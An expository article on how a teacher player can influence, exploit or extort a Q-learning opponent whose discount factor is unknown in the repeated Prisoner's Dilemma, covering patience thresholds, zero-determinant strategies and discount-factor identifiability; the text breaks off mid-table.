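# Teaching a reinforcement learner whose discount factor is unknown: influence and manipulation in repeated games

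## Teachers, learners and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A program, called the learner, tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually comes to favour the actions that have brought the highest rewards. The method grew out of models of how animals and people learn, and engineers now use it to train game-playing programs and robots.

The learner's reward often also depends on another player's behaviour. That player can choose her moves for their effect on what the learner learns, which makes her a teacher, whether she means to help the learner or to profit from it. How much she can achieve depends on the learner's discount factor, which is the weight it gives to later rewards relative to the present one. The teacher usually cannot see this number.

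### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Much of the research on such teaching uses one game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, each between cooperating and defecting. Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, whose 1996 simulations opened the study of teaching Q-learners, used these payoffs:

| | Teacher cooperates | Teacher defects |
|---|---|---|
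| **Learner cooperates** | 10 each | learner −13, teacher 13 |
| **Learner defects** | learner 13, teacher −13 | −6 each |

Defecting earns the learner 3 more than cooperating if the teacher cooperates, and 7 more if she defects. The teacher faces the same incentives. In a single round, two players who each look after their own payoff therefore both defect and get −6 each, although they would get 10 each if both cooperated.

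The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that when the game is repeated, players can punish defection with later defection and reward cooperation with later cooperation. In theory, this fails if both players know which round is the last. They will both defect in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Most studies therefore use games with no known last round.

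### What a teacher can do

In Brafman and Tennenholtz's model, the teacher can influence the learner only through her own moves. She cannot edit the learner's program, pay it a bonus or explain anything to it. They picture two robots that cannot communicate, only one of which knows the surroundings. That robot can do little more than block the other when it heads the wrong way. The teacher knows the payoffs and sees what both players do, while the learner discovers the payoffs by playing.

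Teaching can benefit both players. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) describes a game in which the first player picks Up or Down and the second picks Left or Right. Down always earns the first player one point more than Up. But the second player's best reply to Down is Left, which gives the first player 2 and the second 1, while the best reply to Up is Right, which gives them 3 and 2. By repeatedly playing Up, the first player can teach the second to choose Right, and both end up better off. The first player could also exploit the second by waiting until Right has become a habit and then switching to Down. The first player would then get 4 a round, and the second would get nothing until it learned to play Left again.

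The second player in that game needs no patience, because Right is its best reply in the round it is played. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the learner earns more in the current round by defecting, whatever the teacher does, so anything that makes cooperation worthwhile for the learner has to come in later rounds.

Tit-for-tat is the best-known way to arrange this. The player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A learner that defects once against it receives 13 in that round. To get back to mutual cooperation, the learner must then cooperate for a round while the teacher defects, which gives the learner −13. After that, the payoffs of 10 resume. If the learner keeps defecting, both players get −6. Tit-for-tat became famous by winning both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, but its reputation has slipped since. In a later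 tournament that closely followed Axelrod's rules, it came fourteenth of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Tournament scores are a poor measure of its worth as a teaching method, though, because a teacher may accept losses that a competitor would not.

Grim trigger is harsher. A player using it cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever. After that one defection, the learner can never do better than −6 a round. This is a powerful threat to someone who understands it beforehand. But a trial-and-error learner has to defect to find out how defection is punished, and by then it can no longer restore cooperation.

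### The weight on later rounds

The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to just below 1 by which a reward loses weight for each round it is delayed. A learner with discount factor γ values a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on at

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward of 10 in every round has a discounted sum of 10/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.5 and 100 at γ = 0.9. A reward of −6 in every round is worth −12 and −60 at the same discount factors. With the same payoffs, lasting cooperation is therefore worth 32 more than lasting mutual defection to a learner with γ = 0.5, and 160 more to a learner with γ = 0.9.

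The expression 1/(1 − γ) also serves as a rough horizon, the number of rounds that matter much to the learner, which is 2 at γ = 0.5 and 10 at γ = 0.9. The cut-off is gradual. At γ = 0.9, the first ten rounds account for about 65% of the value of a constant stream, and a reward ten rounds away still counts for 35% of its face value, compared with 0.1% at γ = 0.5. A learner with a high discount factor is called patient, and one with γ = 0 is called myopic because it counts only the immediate reward.

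The discount factor can also be read as the probability that the game continues for another round, which game theorists call the shadow of the future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematics is almost the same under either reading. The difference can matter in practice to a teacher, who may be able to affect the chance of another round by walking away but normally cannot change how much the learner discounts future rewards.

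### How a Q-learner changes its mind

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, is the method behind many of the learners in this field. The program keeps a Q-value for each action in each state, where a state is whatever it records about its present situation. The Q-value is an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows the action. After each round the program adjusts the Q-value of the action it has just taken:

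Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the state the learner was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received, and s′ is the next state. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value available in s′. The learning rate α (alpha) is the share of the new Q-value that comes from the latest experience.

Suppose a learner has α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, Brafman and Tennenholtz's usual settings. Both players cooperated last round, and the learner's Q-value for defecting in that state is 10. It now defects while the teacher cooperates, and receives 13. If the best Q-value in the next state is 30, the reward plus the discounted future value is 13 + 0.9 × 30 = 40. The learner's Q-value for defecting therefore rises from 10 to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13.

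Now suppose the teacher has been punishing defections for some time, and the best Q-value in that following state has fallen to −10. The learner defects and receives 13 as before. This time the bracket is 13 − 9 = 4 and the new Q-value is 9.4, so defecting looks slightly worse even though it has just earned the highest payoff in the game. Punishment affects a Q-learner's estimate of defecting through the discounted value of the following state, which is −9 here.

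Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to the correct Q-values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. This result assumes that the learner's environment has fixed rules. A teacher who always plays tit-for-tat meets that assumption, but she violates it if she changes her strategy as the learner adapts.

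### Settings that can pass for patience

The learning rate is the easiest parameter to confuse with the discount factor, because it determines how much weight past experience keeps, roughly as γ determines how much weight future rewards get. After ten further experiences of the same action in the same state, an old estimate keeps about 35% of its weight at α = 0.1 and almost none at α = 0.5. A slow learner therefore tends to keep cooperating through a bad round or two, which looks to an observer like concern for the long run.

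Simulations support this. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) kept the discount factor at 0.6 and found that learners were more likely to end up cooperating when they had a smaller learning rate and explored less. Two later studies gave the players reputations and varied both the learning rate and the discount factor. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), cooperation appeared only when the learning rate was small and the discount factor was large, and raising the learning rate undermined cooperation even at a discount factor of 0.9. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) varied both from 0.1 to 0.9 and found the same general tendency. If these results carry over, a teacher who sees a learner fail to cooperate cannot tell whether its discount factor is low or its learning rate is high.

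A learner explores when it occasionally chooses an action that doesn't look best to it. Under the simplest rule, ε-greedy, it takes the action with the highest Q-value most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. Brafman and Tennenholtz used a smoother rule that makes actions with higher Q-values more likely. Raising a setting called temperature makes the odds more even. With Q-values of 13 and 10, a learner picks the better action 51% of the time at temperature 75, 73% at temperature 3, and almost always at temperature 0.5. An occasional defection may therefore be exploration rather than a sign that defection has the higher Q-value. A learner at high temperature will also cooperate about half the time before it has learned anything.

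The learner's memory, meaning what its state records, also matters. The Q-learners in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) use a common arrangement in which the state is the last pair of moves, giving four states and eight Q-values. This is enough to connect a defection with the punishment one round later. Brafman and Tennenholtz also studied a "blind" learner with a single state and no discount factor in its update. Adding a discount factor would not have helped, because with only one state every action leads back to the same state, so the same future value enters both Q-values and drops out of the comparison. A learner without memory therefore acts like a myopic one even if γ is set to 0.9.

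### Weighing the future and estimating it

The updates above contain two quantities that are easy to confuse. The discount factor γ is the weight on the future, and the continuation value is the learner's estimate of what it will receive from the next round onward. In a Q-learner, the continuation value is the highest Q-value in the next state. The table shows how the Q-value of 10 changes after a defection with a reward of 13, with α = 0.1 throughout.

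| Discount factor | Continuation value 30 | Continuation value −10 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| γ = 0.5 | 11.8 | 9.8 |
| γ = 0.9 | 13.0 | 9.4 |

A teacher can use her moves to raise or lower the future rewards a learner expects, honestly or otherwise, but she ordinarily can't change its discount factor. If the discount factor is zero, changing these expectations doesn't affect the learner's behavior. The higher the discount factor, the larger the effect of the same change in expectations. A patient learner is therefore easier to discipline and presumably more exposed to a teacher who creates false hopes.

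The teacher may know the discount factor γ exactly, because she has read the program's settings, and still misjudge what the learner has come to expect. Or she may have watched every round and have a fair idea of the learner's expectations without knowing how much weight the learner gives them.

Early in the game, the teacher's observations reveal little about the learner's discount factor γ. Brafman and Tennenholtz start all Q-values at zero. The first time such a learner defects against a cooperating teacher, its Q-value for defecting rises from 0 to 1.3 whatever its discount factor, because γ multiplies an estimate of future reward that is still zero. Patient and myopic learners begin to differ only once that estimate is no longer zero.

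### Why the discount factor is hidden

The designer of a program chooses its discount factor, and different designers choose different values (0.9 and 0.6 in two of the studies above). A person's discount factor is a private preference that a single number may not describe well. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, cite evidence that estimates vary substantially between populations and between kinds of choice, and that people often give extra weight to the immediate present, which a constant γ cannot capture.

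The other player sees only the learner's choices, which depend on γ and the continuation value together. An update with γ = 0.5 and a continuation value of 30 is identical to one with γ = 0.9 and a continuation value of 16.7. Economists call the general form of this difficulty the identification problem. Rawat and Rust explain that even if we knew exactly how often somebody picks each action in each state, we could infer only the differences between Q-values, and many combinations of discount factor, rewards and beliefs produce the same differences. For a learner with four states and two actions, their formula gives 37 unknown numbers and 4 observable ones. Researchers often just assume a discount factor, such as 0.95.

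A teacher has some advantages over an economist, since she may know the payoffs and she chooses how to respond to each move. But a standard solution to the problem is to assume that the decision maker has correct beliefs about what follows each action, and a learner that is still learning violates this assumption almost by definition.

The teacher can also experiment. Abbring and Daljord argue that information about time preference comes from changes in future payoffs that leave current ones alone. One of their examples is a buyer of game consoles who responds to the expected quality of games not yet released. They prove that even this kind of evidence may leave several discount factors possible, although it narrows the candidates considerably. A teacher can produce such a change by punishing defection for two rounds instead of one, which changes the learner's later payoffs but not its payoff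 in the round when it defects. The learner must then experience the new punishment often enough, at a pace that depends on its learning rate and exploration, before she can infer much about γ from its response. Once its behavior has settled, its choice to comply or not places γ above or below a patience threshold, the lowest discount factor at which complying with her strategy is its best choice.

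## What a teacher can demand when the learner's patience is known, and when it is not

Suppose the teacher chooses a strategy and keeps to it, and the learner has finished learning. The learner's Q-values are correct and it always takes the action with the highest one, so it earns the highest discounted sum it can against that strategy. Real Q-learners often fall short of this, as the 1996 experiments in the next section show, but the ideal case can be solved exactly. The payoffs are still those of Brafman and Tennenholtz. Each player gets 10 for mutual cooperation and −6 for mutual defection, and if only one defects, the defector gets 13 and the other gets −13. Unless otherwise stated, the teacher's earnings are undiscounted long-run averages per round.

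### Ordinary cooperation

Take grim trigger first. A learner that always cooperates receives 10 in every round, which is worth 10/(1 − γ). If it defects now, it receives 13 once and −6 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

10/(1 − γ) ≥ 13 − 6γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 10 ≥ 13 − 19γ, so the patience threshold is 3/19, or about 0.158. It is low because defecting earns the learner only 3 more in one round and 16 less in every later round.

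The teacher can do almost as well without permanent punishment. Suppose she responds to a defection by defecting for a fixed number of rounds, then goes back to cooperating whatever the learner did in the meantime. The learner's best reply during the punishment is to defect as well, so it loses 16 in each punished round. One round of punishment deters the learner if 16γ ≥ 3, which gives a threshold of 3/16, or about 0.188. With two rounds, the threshold falls to 0.161. Two rounds therefore deter almost every learner that grim trigger deters, and a single mistake no longer ends cooperation permanently.

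Tit-for-tat is a harder case, because a learner that has fallen into mutual defection must accept −13 for one round to get the payoffs of 10 back. That is at least as good as −6 forever when

−13 + 10γ/(1 − γ) ≥ −6/(1 − γ)

which simplifies to 23γ ≥ 7, or γ ≥ 7/23, about 0.304. *Staying* in cooperation under tit-for-tat takes only 0.158, as under grim trigger. A learner with γ = 0.2 will therefore cooperate with a tit-for-tat teacher for as long as neither of them slips, and will never come back after a slip. Since a learner that still explores will slip sooner or later, the higher threshold is probably the one that matters in practice.

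The two thresholds differ because of the payoffs in Brafman and Tennenholtz's game. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2018) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In that game, grim trigger and tit-for-tat both deter defection when the discount factor is at least 1/3, and the calculation above gives the same threshold for returning to cooperation. Defecting there gains a player 1 whatever the other does. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's game, it gains 3 against a cooperator and 7 against a defector, so the learner gives up more immediate payoff by cooperating while the teacher is still punishing than by cooperating while the teacher cooperates.

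### Asking for more than a fair share

A greedy teacher could defect in every second round, require the learner to cooperate in every round, and defect forever if the learner ever refuses. A compliant learner alternately receives 10 and −13, an average of −1.5, which is still better than the −6 per round from mutual defection. The teacher alternately receives 10 and 13, an average of 11.5.

There are two moments at which the learner might refuse. In a round when the teacher defects, refusing saves it 7 at once, and the calculation gives a threshold of 7/16, or 0.438. In a round when she cooperates, the learner compares

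(10 − 13γ)/(1 − γ²) with 13 − 6γ/(1 − γ)

and complies only if 19γ² − 7γ − 3 ≥ 0, which means γ ≥ 0.622. Oddly, the learner is most tempted to leave in the good round. It gains only 3 by defecting there, but the next thing it would get from staying is −13.

The teacher can weaken that temptation by defecting in a random half of the rounds, so that the learner can no longer take its 10 and quit just before the bad round. Defecting gains the learner 5 on average (half of 3 plus half of 7) and loses it 4.5 in each later round, the difference between −1.5 and −6. The condition is 4.5γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 5, so the threshold drops to 0.526, and the teacher still averages 11.5.

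A learner with γ very close to 1 will accept almost any arrangement that averages more than −6, the average it can always secure by defecting. The teacher could then defect in just under 16 rounds out of every 23 and average nearly 12.09, her Stackelberg value. This is the most a player can earn by announcing a fixed strategy, possibly a random one, to which the other responds optimally. *Optimal Machine Strategies to Commit to in Two-Person Repeated Games* (Zuo and Tang, 2015) gives a linear program for finding the best such strategy when both players are automata, meaning machines that move between internal states as the game goes on.

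All of this depends on the leader's commitment, which works even when the last round is known. In the standard theory, a known last round destroys cooperation. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) constructs a plan for a Prisoner's Dilemma of fixed length, without discounting, in which the leader earns more than she would from mutual cooperation. The plan has two phases, and if the follower disobeys in either, she defects for the rest of the game. The follower earns less than it would from mutual cooperation, but it would earn even less by disobeying.

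### Asking for less

A teacher facing an impatient learner can try generosity instead. Suppose she always cooperates and lets the learner defect unpunished in every second round, but will defect forever if it also defects in the others. In a round when it owes cooperation, the learner can look forward to 13 in the next. It complies if

(10 + 13γ)/(1 − γ²) ≥ 13 − 6γ/(1 − γ)

or 19γ² + 19γ − 3 ≥ 0, which gives a threshold of 0.139. That is a poor bargain. Her own average falls from 10 to −1.5, and in return she gains only the learners between 0.139 and 0.158.

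No strategy works on a learner who is much less patient. The best future the teacher can offer is 13 in every later round, the worst she can threaten is −6, and the learner always gains at least 3 by defecting now. So whatever her strategy, an optimal learner will cooperate even once only if 19γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 3, which means γ must be at least 3/22, or about 0.136.

Patience makes a learner both easier to teach and easier to exploit. The teacher cannot get a learner with γ = 0.1 to cooperate. At γ = 0.3, the learner will cooperate on fair terms but refuse unfair ones, which makes this the safest of the three values for the learner. At γ = 0.9, it will cooperate on fair or unfair terms.

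### Choosing a demand without knowing γ

If the teacher doesn't know the discount factor γ, she has to choose her demand without knowing which side of the threshold the learner is on. If the learner refuses, both get −6 a round. If she considers every value of γ from 0 to 1 equally likely (a uniform prior), the chance of compliance is 1 minus the threshold. With the fair demand, she expects 0.842 × 10 − 0.158 × 6, or about 7.5 a round. If she defects every second round, she expects 0.378 × 11.5 − 0.622 × 6, or about 0.6 a round.

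| What the teacher does while the learner complies | Patience threshold | Her earnings if it complies | Her expected earnings, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, and excuses every second defection | 0.139 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Cooperates in every round | 0.158 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Defects in a random half of the rounds | 0.526 | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| Defects in every second round | 0.622 | 11.5 | 0.6 |

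For "excuses every second defection", read that the learner may defect in alternate rounds.

Under this prior, even mild exploitation lowers the teacher's expected payoff. If she starts from the fair demand and defects at random in 1% of rounds, she gains 0.03 a round from each learner that still complies. But the threshold rises from 0.158 to 0.162, and she loses 16 a round for each learner that no longer complies. Overall, her expected payoff falls by about 0.03.

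Knowing that the learner is reasonably patient does not help the teacher much either. Suppose she is certain that γ is above 0.158, so the fair demand is sure to bring her 10 a round. The alternating demand would bring her 11.5 if γ also exceeds 0.622 and −6 if it does not, so she would risk losing 16 a round to gain 1.5. If p is the probability that γ exceeds 0.622, the alternating demand has the higher expected payoff only when 11.5p − 6(1 − p) > 10, which requires p to be above 16/17.5, or about 91%.

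The uniform prior is a convenience, and a teacher may know something about how designers choose discount factors. A learner with a discount factor of 0.9, the value Brafman and Tennenholtz usually use, would accept every demand in the table. A learner with 0.6, as in the 2023 self-play study, would accept random exploitation but reject alternating exploitation.

She might also make the greedy demand first and fall back on the fair one if the learner refuses. If the learner responds only to her current strategy, she does badly for a few rounds, and she must be willing to drop her threat of permanent defection. A learner that foresees the fallback has a reason to refuse even if it is patient. A later section covers learners that mislead their teacher in this way.

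### Delaying the punishment to measure patience

The teacher can instead try to find out γ before she demands anything unusual. She can learn much more about it by using delay than by making the punishment harsher. Going from one punished round to infinitely many lowers the threshold only from 0.188 to 0.158, so almost all learners react to both in the same way.

Suppose she answers a defection with a single round of defection, but waits d rounds before delivering it and cooperates in the meantime. She doesn't count anything the learner does in the punished round as a new offence. Defecting gains the learner 3 now and costs it 16 after d + 1 rounds, so the punishment deters it only if 16γ^(d+1) ≥ 3, or

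γ ≥ (3/16)^(1/(d+1))

| Rounds of delay, d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patience threshold | 0.188 | 0.433 | 0.572 | 0.658 | 0.715 | 0.846 |

A learner that stops defecting when d = 1 and starts again when d = 2 must have a γ between 0.433 and 0.572. If a delay of three rounds still deters it, γ is at least 0.658, and the teacher knows it would also accept the alternating demand. The tests hurt the teacher, who receives −13 whenever the learner defects against her. They also take time. Each update in ordinary Q-learning passes value back only one step, so a late punishment takes several updates to lower the value the learner assigns to the defection that caused it.

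The larger problem is that a learner whose state records only the last pair of moves cannot connect a punishment with a defection two rounds earlier. When the delayed punishment arrives, its state is the same as it would have been after uninterrupted cooperation. The loss lowers its estimate of cooperation in general but barely changes how its two actions compare. The learner could make the connection only if its state covered at least d + 1 rounds. A learner with γ = 0.95 and a one-round memory will therefore pass the test with no delay and fail every test with a delay, just as a learner with γ = 0.3 would.

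Some tests avoid this problem because the last pair of moves contains everything the learner needs. Under tit-for-tat, the learner's willingness to return from mutual defection shows whether γ is above 0.304. The alternating demand also works with a one-round memory because the teacher's last move reveals her next one, so the demand tests γ against a threshold of 0.622. A learner that fails the delayed test at d = 1 but accepts alternation probably has a short memory. If the leader in Zuo and Tang's setting can record more history than the follower, the leader can work out the follower's machine by brute force and then exploit it.

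### Reading the discount factor from a whole policy

Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi studied a simpler version of the teacher's problem in *What is your discount factor?* (2024). They asked which discount factors are consistent with an agent's behaviour when the observer knows the rewards, the rules of the environment, and the agent's complete policy, meaning the action it would take in every state.

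The analysis builds on a theorem that Smallwood proved in 1966. As γ rises from 0 towards 1, the optimal policy changes at only finitely many points, and at each of them it changes in a single state. Against a tit-for-tat teacher, for example, the learner always defects when γ is below 3/19. Between 3/19 and 7/23 it repeats its own last move, because the teacher is about to copy that move. Above 7/23 it always cooperates. An observer who sees the full policy can tell only which of these three intervals contains γ, and the last one runs from about 0.304 to 1.

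To find the interval, Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues compare the observed policy with every policy that differs from it in one state. For each pair, they find the values of γ at which both policies are equally good by solving for the roots of a polynomial. They then check whether the observed policy is optimal at those points and between them.

The range of discount factors consistent with one observed policy can be wide, so they narrow it by changing the environment. In their simulations, the rewards and transition probabilities changed over 20 stages, the agent adopted the optimal policy for each, and the program kept only the values of γ that fitted every stage so far. The agent's true discount factor was 0.9, and the remaining range was 0.90 to 0.90 after rounding with 10 states and 3 actions, and 0.87 to 0.91 with 50 states and 7 actions. A teacher's strategy is the learner's environment,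 so she does the same thing when she switches strategies.

The teacher has less information, though, because she sees only the states that the game reaches. A learner that always complies never shows how it would behave after a defection. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues leave such partially observed policies to future work. They also assume that the agent finishes learning before each change, which a teacher can wait for but cannot guarantee.

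Small errors by the learner may matter even more. In one of their examples, which has four states, a policy is optimal only if γ is at least 0.91, but it comes within 10% of the best achievable value for any γ from 0.09 upwards. An observer who allows for an agent that is 10% short of optimal therefore learns almost nothing about γ from seeing this policy.

### When the rewards are unknown as well

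The teacher may also be wrong about what the learner is rewarded for. The payoff table could leave out something the learner's designer cares about, such as a penalty for using energy. Working out an agent's rewards from its behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. The discount factor complicates this, because an agent may pass up a distant reward either because it is impatient or because it doesn't value the reward much.

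In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents that choose somewhat randomly but favour better actions. They proved that an observer can recover such an agent's rewards, up to a constant, from its behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. In the first case, the observer must already know both discount factors.

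Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*. They considered several experts who share the same rewards but have different, unknown discount factors. They searched all combinations of discount factors, in steps of 0.01, for ones that could explain the experts' behaviour. With two experts in the simplest environment, every combination had its own reward function that reproduced the behaviour, and about 40% of these functions gave large errors on new tasks. With three experts, in each of the three environments tested, only the true combination could explain the behaviour.

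The result is more encouraging for someone who can watch several versions of a learner with the same rewards than for a teacher with one opponent. Even with three experts, one of the two practical algorithms that Yao and colleagues built ordered the discount factors correctly but got their values wrong, estimating them at about 0, 0.35 and 1 in the simplest environment. A teacher could use these estimates to tell which of three learners is the most patient, but she couldn't safely base a demand on them.

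All of this assumes that a single γ exists. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that the main identifiability results assume exponential discounting, in which each round of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. Some agents may discount hyperbolically, so that the first rounds of delay reduce the weight proportionally more than later ones. Suppose a learner gives a reward n rounds away a weight of 1/(1 + n). It gives the next round a weight of 0.5, like an exponential learner with γ = 0.5, but a punishment four rounds away still has a weight of 0.2, enough to deter it. The delay test would put its γ above 0.65. A teacher who used that estimate to predict how the learner trades this round against the next would overestimate its patience.

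### Extortion without a model of the learner

Because γ is so hard to determine, a teacher would want a strategy that works on any learner. Press and Dyson (2012) seemed to offer one in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. They showed that a player can enforce a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. In an *extortionate* strategy, the teacher's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff is a fixed multiple of the learner's, called the extortion factor, χ (chi).

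The strategy consists of four probabilities, one for each possible outcome of the last round. The probabilities below use the payoffs given here, an extortion factor of 3 with surpluses measured from −6, and the midpoint of the range the formulas allow for the one remaining setting.

| Last round (teacher, learner) | Teacher's surplus | Learner's surplus | Teacher's minus 3 × learner's | Chance that she cooperates next |
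|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 16 | 16 | −32 | 3/4 |
| She cooperated, it defected | −7 | 19 | −64 | 1/2 |
| She defected, it cooperated | 19 | −7 | 40 | 5/16 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson's proof involves a determinant that becomes zero, hence the name zero-determinant strategies, but there is a simpler way to see why they work. After mutual cooperation, the teacher's probability of cooperating goes from 1, since she has just cooperated, to 3/4, a change of −1/4. In the other three rows the changes are −1/2, +5/16 and 0. Each change is the number in the fourth column divided by 128. Over a long game, the changes must average zero, because her rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. So the fourth column must average zero too, which means her surplus is three times the learner's.

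If the learner always defects, both players score −6. The learner earns the most it can, about −0.2 a round, by always cooperating, and the teacher then earns 11.3. Whenever the learner improves its own score, the teacher gains three times as much. As χ grows, the teacher's best score approaches 12.09, the same Stackelberg value as before, and the learner's incentive to cooperate approaches zero.

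Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of opponent. An "evolutionary" player adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score and doesn't consider that the teacher might change hers. In simulations with χ = 5 and the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they varied how easily such a player could change each part of its strategy. In every run, the player eventually gave the teacher the highest score her strategy allows, although they did not prove that this always happens. An opponent with a theory of mind, which sees that the teacher might give way, can refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms. The game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with little. Refusing is useless if the teacher has fixed her strategy and will not revise it.

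As *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* explains, the folk theorem of game theory had long shown that repeated games have many equilibria in which one player earns more than the other. Press and Dyson added a simple strategy that guarantees the teacher never earns less than her opponent.

The guarantee concerns the relation between the scores, however, and the learner still has to want to cooperate. Press and Dyson's evolutionary player has no theory of mind, but it is extremely patient, since it judges its behaviour by the long-run average. A learner that discounts may choose otherwise. After a round of mutual defection, this teacher is certain to defect again, so cooperating costs the learner 7. In return, her chance of cooperating in the following round rises from 0 to 5/16. Her cooperation is worth 23 to a cooperating learner in that round and also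 makes her more likely to cooperate later, which brings its value to 23/(1 − 7γ/16). The condition is therefore

(5/16)γ × 23/(1 − 7γ/16) ≥ 7

and the threshold is 28/41, or 0.683. The other three situations have lower thresholds. Defecting at random in half the rounds earned the teacher slightly more from learners with γ as low as 0.526, but only with a threat of permanent defection. The extra patience that extortion requires is the price of letting the learner come back.

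### Extortion when the future is discounted

Later work extended these strategies to games in which both players' payoffs are discounted at the same rate, usually because the game ends with some probability after each round. Ichinose and Masuda (2017), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, derived the lowest discount factor at which the strategies exist. With this game's payoffs, it is 7/23, or about 0.304. This minimum is the same for extortion, for a "generous" version in which the teacher bears the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation, and for "equalizers", which fix the learner's score at a chosen value whatever the learner does.

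To hold the learner's total constant, a teacher using an equalizer strategy has to take back the 3 the learner gains by defecting against a cooperator, and make up for the 7 it loses by cooperating with a defector. She can do this only in later rounds, where she can move the learner's payoff by at most 16 a round. She therefore needs 16γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 3 and 16γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 7. The same two fractions reappear because a learner makes these same comparisons under grim trigger and when it considers returning to tit-for-tat.

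A player who uses a single equalizer teaches the learner nothing, since the learner has no reason to prefer one action over another. But Press and Dyson noticed that a player could switch between equalizers to make the learner's score high or low depending on any feature of its past behaviour, such as a pattern in its last 1,000 moves. The player would have to switch slowly enough for the learner to notice.

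Extortion follows a stranger pattern, because milder extortion requires a higher discount factor. According to Ichinose and Masuda's formula, an extortion factor of 3 requires a discount factor of at least 0.556, while a factor of 2 requires at least 0.673. At a discount factor of 0.9, the smallest possible extortion factor is 1.19. Dimou and McAvoy (2025) prove in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* that a teacher cannot enforce exactly equal payoffs at any discount factor below 1. For example, if the teacher plays tit-for-tat against a learner that always defects, the learner gets 13 and the teacher gets −13 in the first round, and they score the same in every later round. The first-round gap of 26 disappears from the average in an endless game without discounting, but remains when payoffs are discounted.

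The greedier relation is therefore easier to enforce. This seems to contradict the earlier thresholds, where greed required more patience, but the difference comes from when the teacher takes her share. At 0.556, the lowest discount factor for χ = 3, she defects in the first round, then cooperates whenever the learner has just cooperated. If the learner always cooperates, she gets 13 once and then 10 in every later round. The first round carries 44% of the total weight, so her discounted average is 11.3, but over a long game she would earn no more than a fair teacher does.

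Dimou and McAvoy show that a simple strategy that looks back only one round can enforce any relation that a strategy with unlimited memory can, so a more complex strategy wouldn't get around these limits. They also give a formula for the minimum discount factor, which they explain by the teacher's need to offset each departure from the target in later rounds. A short game leaves too few rounds to do this. *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (2021) finds that as errors in observing the other player's moves become more frequent, these strategies exist only at high discount factors. For games with more than two players, *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019) gives separate thresholds for extortion and generosity.

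The teacher still has to know the discount factor γ, because it appears in the formulas for her probabilities. If γ stands for the chance of another round, she may well know it. If the learner has its own, lower discount factor, she can still enforce the relation between payoffs discounted at *her* rate, but the learner is maximising its payoff discounted at its own rate and may prefer to defect.

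People, at least, often give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which subjects played against computer programs that used either extortionate or generous strategies. When the game was long enough and the subjects knew they faced a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given. The subjects eventually cooperated about as often with both kinds. One would expect this from Press and Dyson's argument, since there is little point in holding out against a program whose strategy is fixed.

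## Teaching Q-learners to cooperate: the 1996 experiments of Brafman and Tennenholtz

A patience threshold describes a learner that has finished learning, whereas Brafman and Tennenholtz studied what a teacher can do while the learner is still learning. They found that a teaching method can work on a learner that values future rewards but fail on one that doesn't.

Brafman and Tennenholtz came to teaching from an engineering problem. A designer controls some of the machines in a shared workplace but wants all of them to behave well. In the first half of the study, the other machines are fully rational. The designer programs some of her own to punish any machine that breaks the rules, and the other machines know this in advance. In one example, a rule-breaker gains 8 when it meets an ordinary machine and loses 7 when it meets a punisher, so the designer needs more than eight punishers for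 every seven ordinary machines. If she has enough, no machine breaks the rules and the punishers never have to act. The second half of the study deals with trial-and-error learners, which such a threat cannot deter in advance.

### Which games are hard to teach

Suppose the teacher wants the learner to prefer the "good" one of its two actions. She also has two actions, I and II, and the learner's payoffs are as follows.

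| | Teacher plays I | Teacher plays II |
|---|---|---|
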